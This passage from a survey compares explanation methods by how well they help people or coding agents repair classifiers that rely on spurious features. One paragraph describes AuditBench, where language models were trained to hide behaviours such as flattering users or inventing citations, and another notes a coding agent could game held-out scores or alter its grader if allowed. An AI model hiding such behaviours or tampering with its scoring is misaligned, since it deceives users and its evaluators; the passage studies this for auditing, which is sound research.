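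| ClArC, augmentative version | 20 | 92.5% | 6.3% |
| Edit the last layer | 1 | 92.9% | 2.6% |
| Edit layers chosen by attribution | 1 | 93.7% | 1.3% |

With one cleaned image, switching from retraining to editing lowers the attack's success by 70 points. Choosing the layer by attribution lowers it by about one more point. Attribution seems to help, but most of the reduction comes from editing. Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a network one at a time and found that the results varied a great deal. Instead of using attribution, an engineer could simply try each layer this way and keep the edit that works best.

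On real photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection, attribution made a somewhat larger difference. Some of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and the original classifier was 26 points more accurate on images with patches than on images without. Editing the last layer reduced this gap to 4.5 points, and editing the chosen layers reduced it to 1.5. The gap shrank because accuracy on images with patches fell, from 87.5% to 62.5% when the chosen layers were edited. Accuracy on images without patches stayed at about 61%, so the repaired classifier was no better at judging the lesions themselves.

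The gap in accuracy between images with and without a pattern can be small because accuracy is low on both. In a test with a planted pattern on CIFAR-10, the projective version of ClArC reduced the gap to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the affected class was then 17% with or without the pattern.

### Changing only the attribution method

To compare attribution methods fairly, an evaluator has to keep the repair the same and swap only the method. Ghitu and colleagues did this for the gradient penalty by replacing the gradient with SmoothGrad, its noise-averaged version. They tested both on several faults:

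- **Digits:** a grey patch whose shade reveals the digit in the training data
- **Skin images:** a planted patch whose colour reveals the diagnosis
- **Film reviews:** the word "spielberg" at the start of positive reviews and "jonah" at the start of negative ones
- **ISIC:** the coloured patches next to benign lesions
- **Plants:** the background in microscope images of leaves

The first three faults are planted, and the other two occur naturally. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group of test cases where it did worst.

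| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | SmoothGrad penalty | Adv-R⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 22.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| Skin images | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Film reviews | 0.1% | 64.7% | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 79.2% |

Either of the first two penalties raises the worst group's accuracy by 9 to 69 points. Replacing the gradient with SmoothGrad changes that accuracy by less than 4 points, sometimes for the worse. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the choice between the gradient and SmoothGrad hardly matters for this measure.

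On ISIC, the classifier's average accuracy across the groups was 82.0% without a penalty, 72.5% with the gradient penalty and 86.2% with SmoothGrad. The standard deviations were about 1 point, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. An engineer who looked only at accuracy on the worst group would miss them.

Adv-R⁴ was clearly better on film reviews and plants. The researchers did not run Cert-R⁴ on the reviews, but it beat Adv-R⁴ on the other four datasets, with 94.7% on digits and 82.3% on plants. Both still use the gradient as the attribution, which suggests that *where* training penalises the gradient can matter more than whether it smooths the gradient.

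Gradient penalties did less well in *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025), which trained 30 models per setting on small sets of images. The penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. In one test, models learned to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, and then had to classify plain triangles and circles. With 100 balanced training images, average accuracy was 62.3% with labels only and 60.6% with the gradient penalty.

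Tao and Shokri suggest two reasons. Attributions may misdescribe what the network uses, and the penalty and the ordinary loss may push the weights in opposite directions, so that training makes little progress. Their method instead alternates between two steps. The first trains the network on the labels. The second shows it only the relevant part of each image and trains an extra layer to make the whole image's features resemble the features of that part. This raised accuracy in the test above to 81.3%.

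The results on decoys and on small datasets may be compatible. When a planted patch badly misleads the classifier, training it to ignore the patch brings a large gain. In the fox and cat images, the main problem was too little data, and learning what to ignore helps less than learning what to look at. Tao and Shokri's method uses people's annotations without computing any attributions, so at least some of the value of an annotation doesn't depend on a good attribution method.

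They also object that if the engineer already knows which feature is spurious, it may be simpler and more effective to remove it from the data and retrain. This objection matters for faults like the watermark. It is strong when the feature is easy to cut out, but weaker when removal would leave a telltale gap or destroy relevant parts of the image.

In their typology of methods against shortcuts, Friedrich and colleagues compared a wider range of repairs. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* reports that they found no method best on every evaluation, and Tao and Shokri cite the same work as evidence that explanation-based penalties often fail to beat ordinary training. These penalties often differ in more than the attribution method. For example, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) rewards a network for using relevant features, whereas the gradient penalty discourages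 the use of irrelevant ones. If HINT yields a better classifier, it is hard to say whether the attribution method or the reward made the difference.

The experiments above give little evidence about which attribution method to use for the other repairs. The workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments all saw LIME explanations. CAIPI can work with any local explanation method, but Teso and Kersting used LIME. In their main comparisons, Yang and colleagues tested their editing method against other repairs, without replacing Integrated Gradients with another attribution method.

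### When irrelevant regions help as much

*A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) includes a control that most repair experiments lack. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture. Models often ignore the picture and give the answer that was most common for similar questions in the training data, such as "yellow" for the colour of a banana. Several methods, including HINT, try to prevent this by training the model to rely on the regions of the picture that people consider relevant.

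Shrestha and colleagues trained models with irrelevant regions instead of relevant ones, and accuracy improved by about as much. They concluded that the extra training objective acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the common answers too closely. A simpler form of regularisation, which needed no annotations, came close to the best results of the time.

A repair can therefore work for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content. If an evaluator compares a penalty only with ordinary training, the difference includes both the benefit of pointing to the right features and the benefit of having any penalty at all.

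Ghitu and colleagues found signs of the same problem with image classifiers. They reduced the share of training images that had masks and kept all other settings, including weight decay, the same. The worst-group accuracy of the methods that used weight decay barely changed. The researchers suspect that weight decay may be the main protection against spurious features in many earlier methods, or that those methods at least need it.

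This conclusion may not hold for every repair. The fault in VQA lies mostly in the questions, so a penalty might reduce it without pointing to the right part of the picture. The right location should matter more when the fault is in the picture. Location also matters in the linear example, where masking the watermark gives weights of 0.9 for the shadow and 0.1 for the watermark. Masking the shadow by mistake reverses these weights, and masking an unrelated third feature leaves both at ½.

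The other reason comes from Ghitu and colleagues' own method. On digits, Cert-R⁴ used no weight decay, and it kept its high worst-group accuracy as they removed masks until there were none left. Misplaced masks also made R⁴ less effective, especially where the masks were large. Enlarging the masks did the most harm because they then covered relevant features, while shrinking them made little difference. So the content of the annotations did matter here. However, these tests varied the masks that people supply, not the attributions, so they don't show that a more faithful attribution would lead to a better repair.

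### Why not just keep the features with the largest attributions?

An engineer might skip the annotations and delete the features with small attributions. In *Shapley Values for Feature Selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen argue against using Shapley values this way. Their simple counterexamples show that the properties that make the Shapley value a fair division of credit can work against choosing a good set of features.

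Suppose features A and B carry the same information, so that using either one or both raises accuracy by 8 points. Feature C always adds 2 points. If we divide the accuracy gain among the features, as SAGE does, the Shapley values are 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. Keeping the two features with the highest values, A and B, gives a gain of 8 points, while keeping A and C would give 10. Removing B from the full set doesn't change accuracy, despite its value of 4, but removing C lowers accuracy by 2 points.

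The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over many sets of features, but the engineer needs to know what the feature adds to the set that the final classifier will use.

The size of an attribution is an even worse guide when some features are spurious. The watermark may have the largest attribution because the classifier wrongly relies on it, and a rule that keeps features with large attributions would keep the watermark too. Deleting every feature with a large attribution would also remove useful ones. Even if only the watermark is deleted, the retrained classifier may switch to another distinctive mark in the hospital's images. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied more heavily on other shortcuts after a repair removed some of them.

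Attributions can still suggest which features to investigate. To decide whether to delete one, the engineer should retrain without it and measure accuracy on data from the setting where the classifier will be used.

### A fair comparison of repairs

To credit an explanation method with a better classifier, an evaluator needs to keep everything else the same:

1. **Fault:** use the same training data and the same fault, and confirm that the classifier relies on it.
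2. **Repair:** use one repair method throughout and change only the explanation.
3. **Annotations:** give every penalty the same masks. If people use the explanations to decide what to mark, fix the time they have instead, since their marks are then part of the result.
4. **Tuning:** try the same number of settings in every condition, including different strengths of weight decay, and choose among them with the same validation data.
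5. **Seeds:** repeat each condition with the same set of random seeds, and report accuracy by group.

The tuning data can have a large effect on the result. If the validation images include many healthy patients with watermarks, choosing the classifier that scores best on them will favour one that relies less on the watermark. A method that is allowed to train more classifiers therefore has an advantage, even if its explanations are useless.

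The number of repetitions matters because worst-group accuracy can vary greatly between runs. On the plant images, the gradient penalty did 2.9 points better than SmoothGrad, but the standard deviations between runs were 20.6 and 24.5 points. If these are typical, an evaluator would need about 900 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.9 points at the 5% significance level. Fewer might be enough if using the same seeds for both methods made their results much more alike. Pooling results over many faults is probably more practical.

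The evaluator also needs three controls, which the table illustrates with invented results.

| Condition | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same retraining, no explanation | 60% |
| Random explanation | 68% |
| Explanation method A | 70% |
| Explanation method B | 75% |
| Reweighting groups, no explanation | 74% |

Method A improves the classifier by 10 points compared with no explanation. But a random explanation improves it by 8, so only 2 points come from A's information about the classifier. For method B, 7 points come from such information. When the repair uses a gradient penalty, the random control penalises randomly chosen features. When people do the repair, the evaluator can show them attributions in the usual format but shuffled among the features as the control.

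Reweighting groups is a standard repair that needs no attributions. Suppose there are 1,000 X-rays in these groups:

| Patients | With watermark | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 |

If each image in the two small groups counts nine times as much during training, the watermark becomes equally common among diseased and healthy patients, so it no longer predicts disease. In the invented results, this weighting works almost as well as method B.

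To reweight, the engineer has to know about the watermark and label the images that have it, so reweighting is a control for the repair, not for the discovery of the fault. If an explanation revealed the watermark, it deserves credit for that even if reweighting is the better repair. Reweighting is also impossible when a group is empty, as with the "movie" decoy, and the engineer would need counterexamples or new data instead.

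### Letting a coding agent do the repair

Running all these conditions with human engineers would be slow and expensive. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model instead. Its benchmark, EvalXRL, has been designed but has no results yet. The benchmark is for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.

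The researchers first introduce a known fault into the agent's training code or its environment. In one example, an agent that collects treasure on a grid has a setting that makes it undervalue future rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. In another, a temperature sensor in a data centre reads 5°C too high. In a third, the code contains no error, but the cooling system has trained only on summer weather and has to work in winter.

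A coding agent, by default a frontier language model with simple programming tools, then tries to repair the faulty agent. It receives one explanation method, with the method's papers, documentation and software. It can read the code, run experiments, change settings, retrain the faulty agent and use the explanation method as often as its budget allows. If an explanation suggests a cause, the coding agent can test it and request another explanation.

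The score is the repaired agent's performance on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over several attempts. Nobody has to judge whether the coding agent described the fault correctly. The scoring software runs in a separate container that the coding agent cannot alter, and neither container has internet access.

In the lower of two controls, the coding agent gets the same task without an explanation method. In the upper control, which Rachum and colleagues call a cheat oracle, it gets a description of the problem in plain language. If the average scores are 0.6 without a method, 0.7 with one and 0.9 with the oracle, the method achieves a third of the possible improvement.

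Rachum and colleagues have good reason to take the lower control seriously. They cite ALMANACS, a benchmark that tests how well a language model predicts another model's behaviour, and no explanation method there did better than giving no explanation. In Pando, which they also cite, most methods that inspect a model's internals did no better than just questioning the model with the same budget.

Much of this design would also work for classifiers. An evaluator could plant a watermark, a decoy word or wrong labels, give a coding agent the training code and one explanation method, and score the classifier it submits. The agent could choose any of the repairs above, so the score would depend on both finding and fixing the fault. To measure what the attribution contributes to the repair itself, the evaluator would still need a separate experiment that uses the same repair every time.

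A classifier has no reward signal, so the score would have to come from labelled test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The coding agent must not see these data or receive repeated scores on them, because it could then improve the classifier by trial and error. The evaluator would also need a control in which the agent receives random explanations, and would need to avoid well-known faults, because a language model that has read about grey patches on handwritten digits may look for one straight away, whichever explanation method it has.

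The results might not apply to people. A coding agent can read thousands of attributions as numbers, while an engineer looks at a few heatmaps, so a method might suit one but not the other. Rachum and colleagues plan to calibrate the two against each other. They also point out that coding agents increasingly do this engineering work themselves, so it is useful to know which explanations help them.

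## Whether high-scoring explanations are the useful ones

Experiments on repair are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if a method's faithfulness score predicted how useful the method is. The few studies that compared explanations' scores with their usefulness found little or no relationship. But one of them compared only six methods, and another used scores that don't measure faithfulness, so these studies are weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter.

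### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by how well people learn to predict a classifier's output. Participants studied images together with the classifier's predictions, with or without attribution maps. They then predicted its output for new images, this time without any maps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ study images is

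$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{A(\text{people who studied } K \text{ images with explanations})}{A(\text{people who studied } K \text{ images without})}$$

where $A$ is the share of new images on which a person's prediction matches the classifier's output, whether or not that output is right. Participants studied three batches of five images and answered seven questions after each batch. The overall score, Utility, is the area under the curve of Utility-$K$. In this experiment it is close to the average of the three ratios.

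There were three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves:** the classifier relies on the background, such as snow, and participants need to notice this bias.
- **Leaves:** the classifier distinguishes two plant families that people cannot separate by leaf shape, and participants need to discover how it does so.
- **Foxes:** a ResNet50 often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and participants need to understand its mistakes.

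In the first and third tasks, the classifier misclassified half of the images, so people who named the animal correctly every time would have matched the classifier's answer only half the time. Each task had about 240 participants, in eight groups of 30. One group saw no explanations, and another saw a control map that highlights eye-catching areas without using the classifier. The table shows the Utility scores, with statistically significant gains in bold.

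| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Explanations clearly helped people predict the classifier's output on huskies and wolves. After five study images, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen none. The gains on leaves were smaller, and no method helped with the foxes.

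Utility scores from different tasks are hard to compare because they are ratios. Without explanations, people did better on leaves than on huskies and wolves, so there was less room for improvement on leaves. Perfect predictions would have given a Utility of about 1.33 on leaves and 1.63 on huskies and wolves, which made Grad-CAM's 1.34 impossible on leaves.

Colin and colleagues compared Utility with faithfulness, which they measured as 1 minus the deletion score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. In the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. The researchers warn that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

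That warning is stronger than the data support. With six methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The differences in Utility on foxes may be pure noise, which no score could predict. The usefulness of the six methods also changed between tasks, with a rank correlation of only about −0.1 between the first two columns of the table. A score that ranked the methods the same way on both tasks would have to be wrong about at least one of them. Deletion rankings also depend on the baseline, so another baseline might have given a different result.

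### Judging whether a label is correct

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay participants a different task. Participants saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. Most also saw one kind of explanation. The kinds included Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class the highest possible score, and a map of the most prominent object, made by a program that does not use the classifier.

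| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs. These averages therefore depend heavily on how readily people reject a label, as well as on what they learn from an explanation.

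Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three automatic scores predicted people's accuracy on individual images. All three scores compare the map with a hand-drawn box around the object, for example by checking whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dog dataset and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets.

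Agreement with a hand-drawn box measures plausibility, so this result provides little evidence about deletion scores. The test also used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so anyone who accepted the label was right, whatever the map highlighted. As few as two people saw each image with a given explanation, which made accuracy on each image very noisy, and such noise tends to weaken any correlation.

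### Making explanations less correct

Explanation methods differ in more than faithfulness, including in how sharp or cluttered their maps look, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of the explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They generated curves of 200 points by adding a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, to a random walk. A simulated AI labelled curves with an added peak A and those with an added valley B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

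A heatmap highlighted the region that supposedly determined the label. For one group of participants, the highlighted region overlapped completely with the true one. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% overlapped. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more. They saw heatmaps throughout, but these didn't reveal the label because they highlighted peaks and valleys in the same way.

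| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who correctly described the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, which is good evidence that correctness can matter. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

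Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. A steady decline would also fit the results, since the estimated losses for the first two steps were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. Accuracy at 70% overlap was already so close to chance that it could not fall much further.

When the heatmaps were completely correct (100% overlap), 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, but most of the others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. An average score can therefore hide that a better explanation helps some people a lot and others not at all.

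The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or harmful. It also used no trained model or real explanation method. An overlap of 85% does not correspond to any particular deletion score, so it is unclear whether real methods differ enough to matter to people.

### Evidence from automated investigators

Two benchmarks use language models in place of people. Both study language models, not classifiers with the usual input attributions, so they are only indirect evidence here.

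Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Another language model, the investigator, then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Several tools that revealed relevant evidence when tested by themselves did not improve this figure. The investigator never used a text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When another model generated varied prompts for the same tool, success rose to 58.0%. Some tools distracted the investigator. One that steered the model being investigated towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

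The older benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), does include two input attributions, attention and Integrated Gradients. GPT-4 read ten similar questions, with two small language models' answers and explanations of those answers, and then predicted how the models would answer new yes/no questions. Averaged over all topics, none of the four explanation methods led to better predictions than giving no explanation. GPT-4 did predict better when given explanations known to be correct, so the methods didn't fail simply because it couldn't use explanations.

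### Why a good score may not help

A deletion score tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. To predict how the classifier will label a new fox, a person also needs to know what about those pixels matters. A map that highlights the ears does not show whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is why explanations failed on foxes. They measured how similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked, and found that the methods were less useful when the similarity was higher. But they tested only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

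Deciding whether a label is correct requires another kind of information. The three similar training images helped on ImageNet because they often showed that the predicted class looked quite different from the photograph. Guo and colleagues also found, in an analysis of chest X-rays, that similar cases contained more information about whether a patient had the disease than LIME or SHAP explanations did. Even an attribution that describes the classifier perfectly may contain little information about the patient.

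An explanation may also be too complicated to use. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after people in a pilot study found the maps too noisy to be useful. Colin and colleagues measured each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. The simplest maps were the most useful on huskies and wolves, where a blurry map is enough to show that the classifier uses snow. But the gradient tied for first place on leaves, perhaps because veins and leaf edges require fine detail.

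People can trust an explanation too much, and deletion scores don't measure how persuasive it is. Some of the dog photographs contained subtle changes designed to fool the classifier, and people who saw an explanation tended to accept more of the resulting wrong labels. A heatmap on a dog's body looks reasonable whatever the breed label. In the experiment with curves, 40% of participants in the 70% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's average accuracy was only 54.4%.

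People can sometimes see the answer without an explanation. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and adding a heatmap raised this to at most 88.8%, so about half of the improvement came without one. If people can already do a task well, even large differences in faithfulness may have no effect. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

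Finally, a higher score may come from a part of the explanation that the repair doesn't use. Suppose two methods both rank the watermark on an X-ray first, but one ranks the remaining pixels much better. That method will get a better deletion score, but an engineer who erases the watermark and retrains will end up with the same classifier whichever method they use.

### Can an unfaithful explanation help?

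Defenders of faithfulness scores can reply that an unfaithful explanation helps only by luck. For example, a method might highlight the background of every photograph, whatever the classifier uses. If 10 of 50 classifiers rely on the background, the method will seem to detect all 10 faults, but it will also wrongly indicate that the other 40 rely on the background. An experiment that tested only the 10 faulty classifiers would make the method look excellent because it would leave out those 40 errors.

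The evidence supports this reply when the task is to predict the model's output. The control map, which did not depend on the classifier, had Utility scores of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so it gave no real help on any of the three tasks. Shifting the heatmaps on the curves made people's predictions worse. Both results suggest that an explanation has to be reasonably accurate before people can learn anything about a model from it, but neither shows that the most faithful method is the most useful.

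The reply is less convincing when success depends on something other than knowledge of the model. When people judged labels, the map of the most prominent object did about as well as Grad-CAM. People who saw it rejected more labels, which helped them when the classifier was wrong. In visual question answering, irrelevant regions helped about as much as relevant ones because the extra penalty itself was useful. These gains had identifiable causes, so they were not just luck, but an evaluator should not credit them to an accurate description of the model.

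### Predicting, understanding and repairing

People can predict a model's labels without being able to say how it works. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the AI's labels with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, while others may have learned to read the heatmaps without working out the rule.

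Being able to predict a model's decisions is even less of a guarantee that someone can repair it. An engineer who wrongly believes that the X-ray classifier uses the lung shadow can still predict most of its decisions if the shadow and the watermark usually occur together. But if the engineer erases the shadow from the training images and retrains the classifier, it can keep using the watermark.

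Repair doesn't always require understanding, since an engineer may find a good fix by trial and error. Rachum and colleagues treat fidelity measures, prediction tests and repair as different definitions of what it means to understand a system. They argue for repair when the user is a developer.

None of the experiments described here, whether with people or automated investigators, asked anyone to repair a model. Colin and colleagues measured prediction, as did Mills and colleagues. Baer and colleagues measured both prediction and whether people could describe the rule. Sheshadri and colleagues measured whether an investigator could identify a hidden behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues measured whether people could recognise a wrong label. These results give good reason to doubt that a higher score means a more useful explanation, but they don't show whether faithfulness scores predict successful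 repairs.

A direct test would score many explanation methods for faithfulness, use each in the same repair, and compare the scores with the accuracy of the repaired classifiers. Testing 20 methods instead of six would lower the correlation needed for significance from 0.81 to about 0.44.
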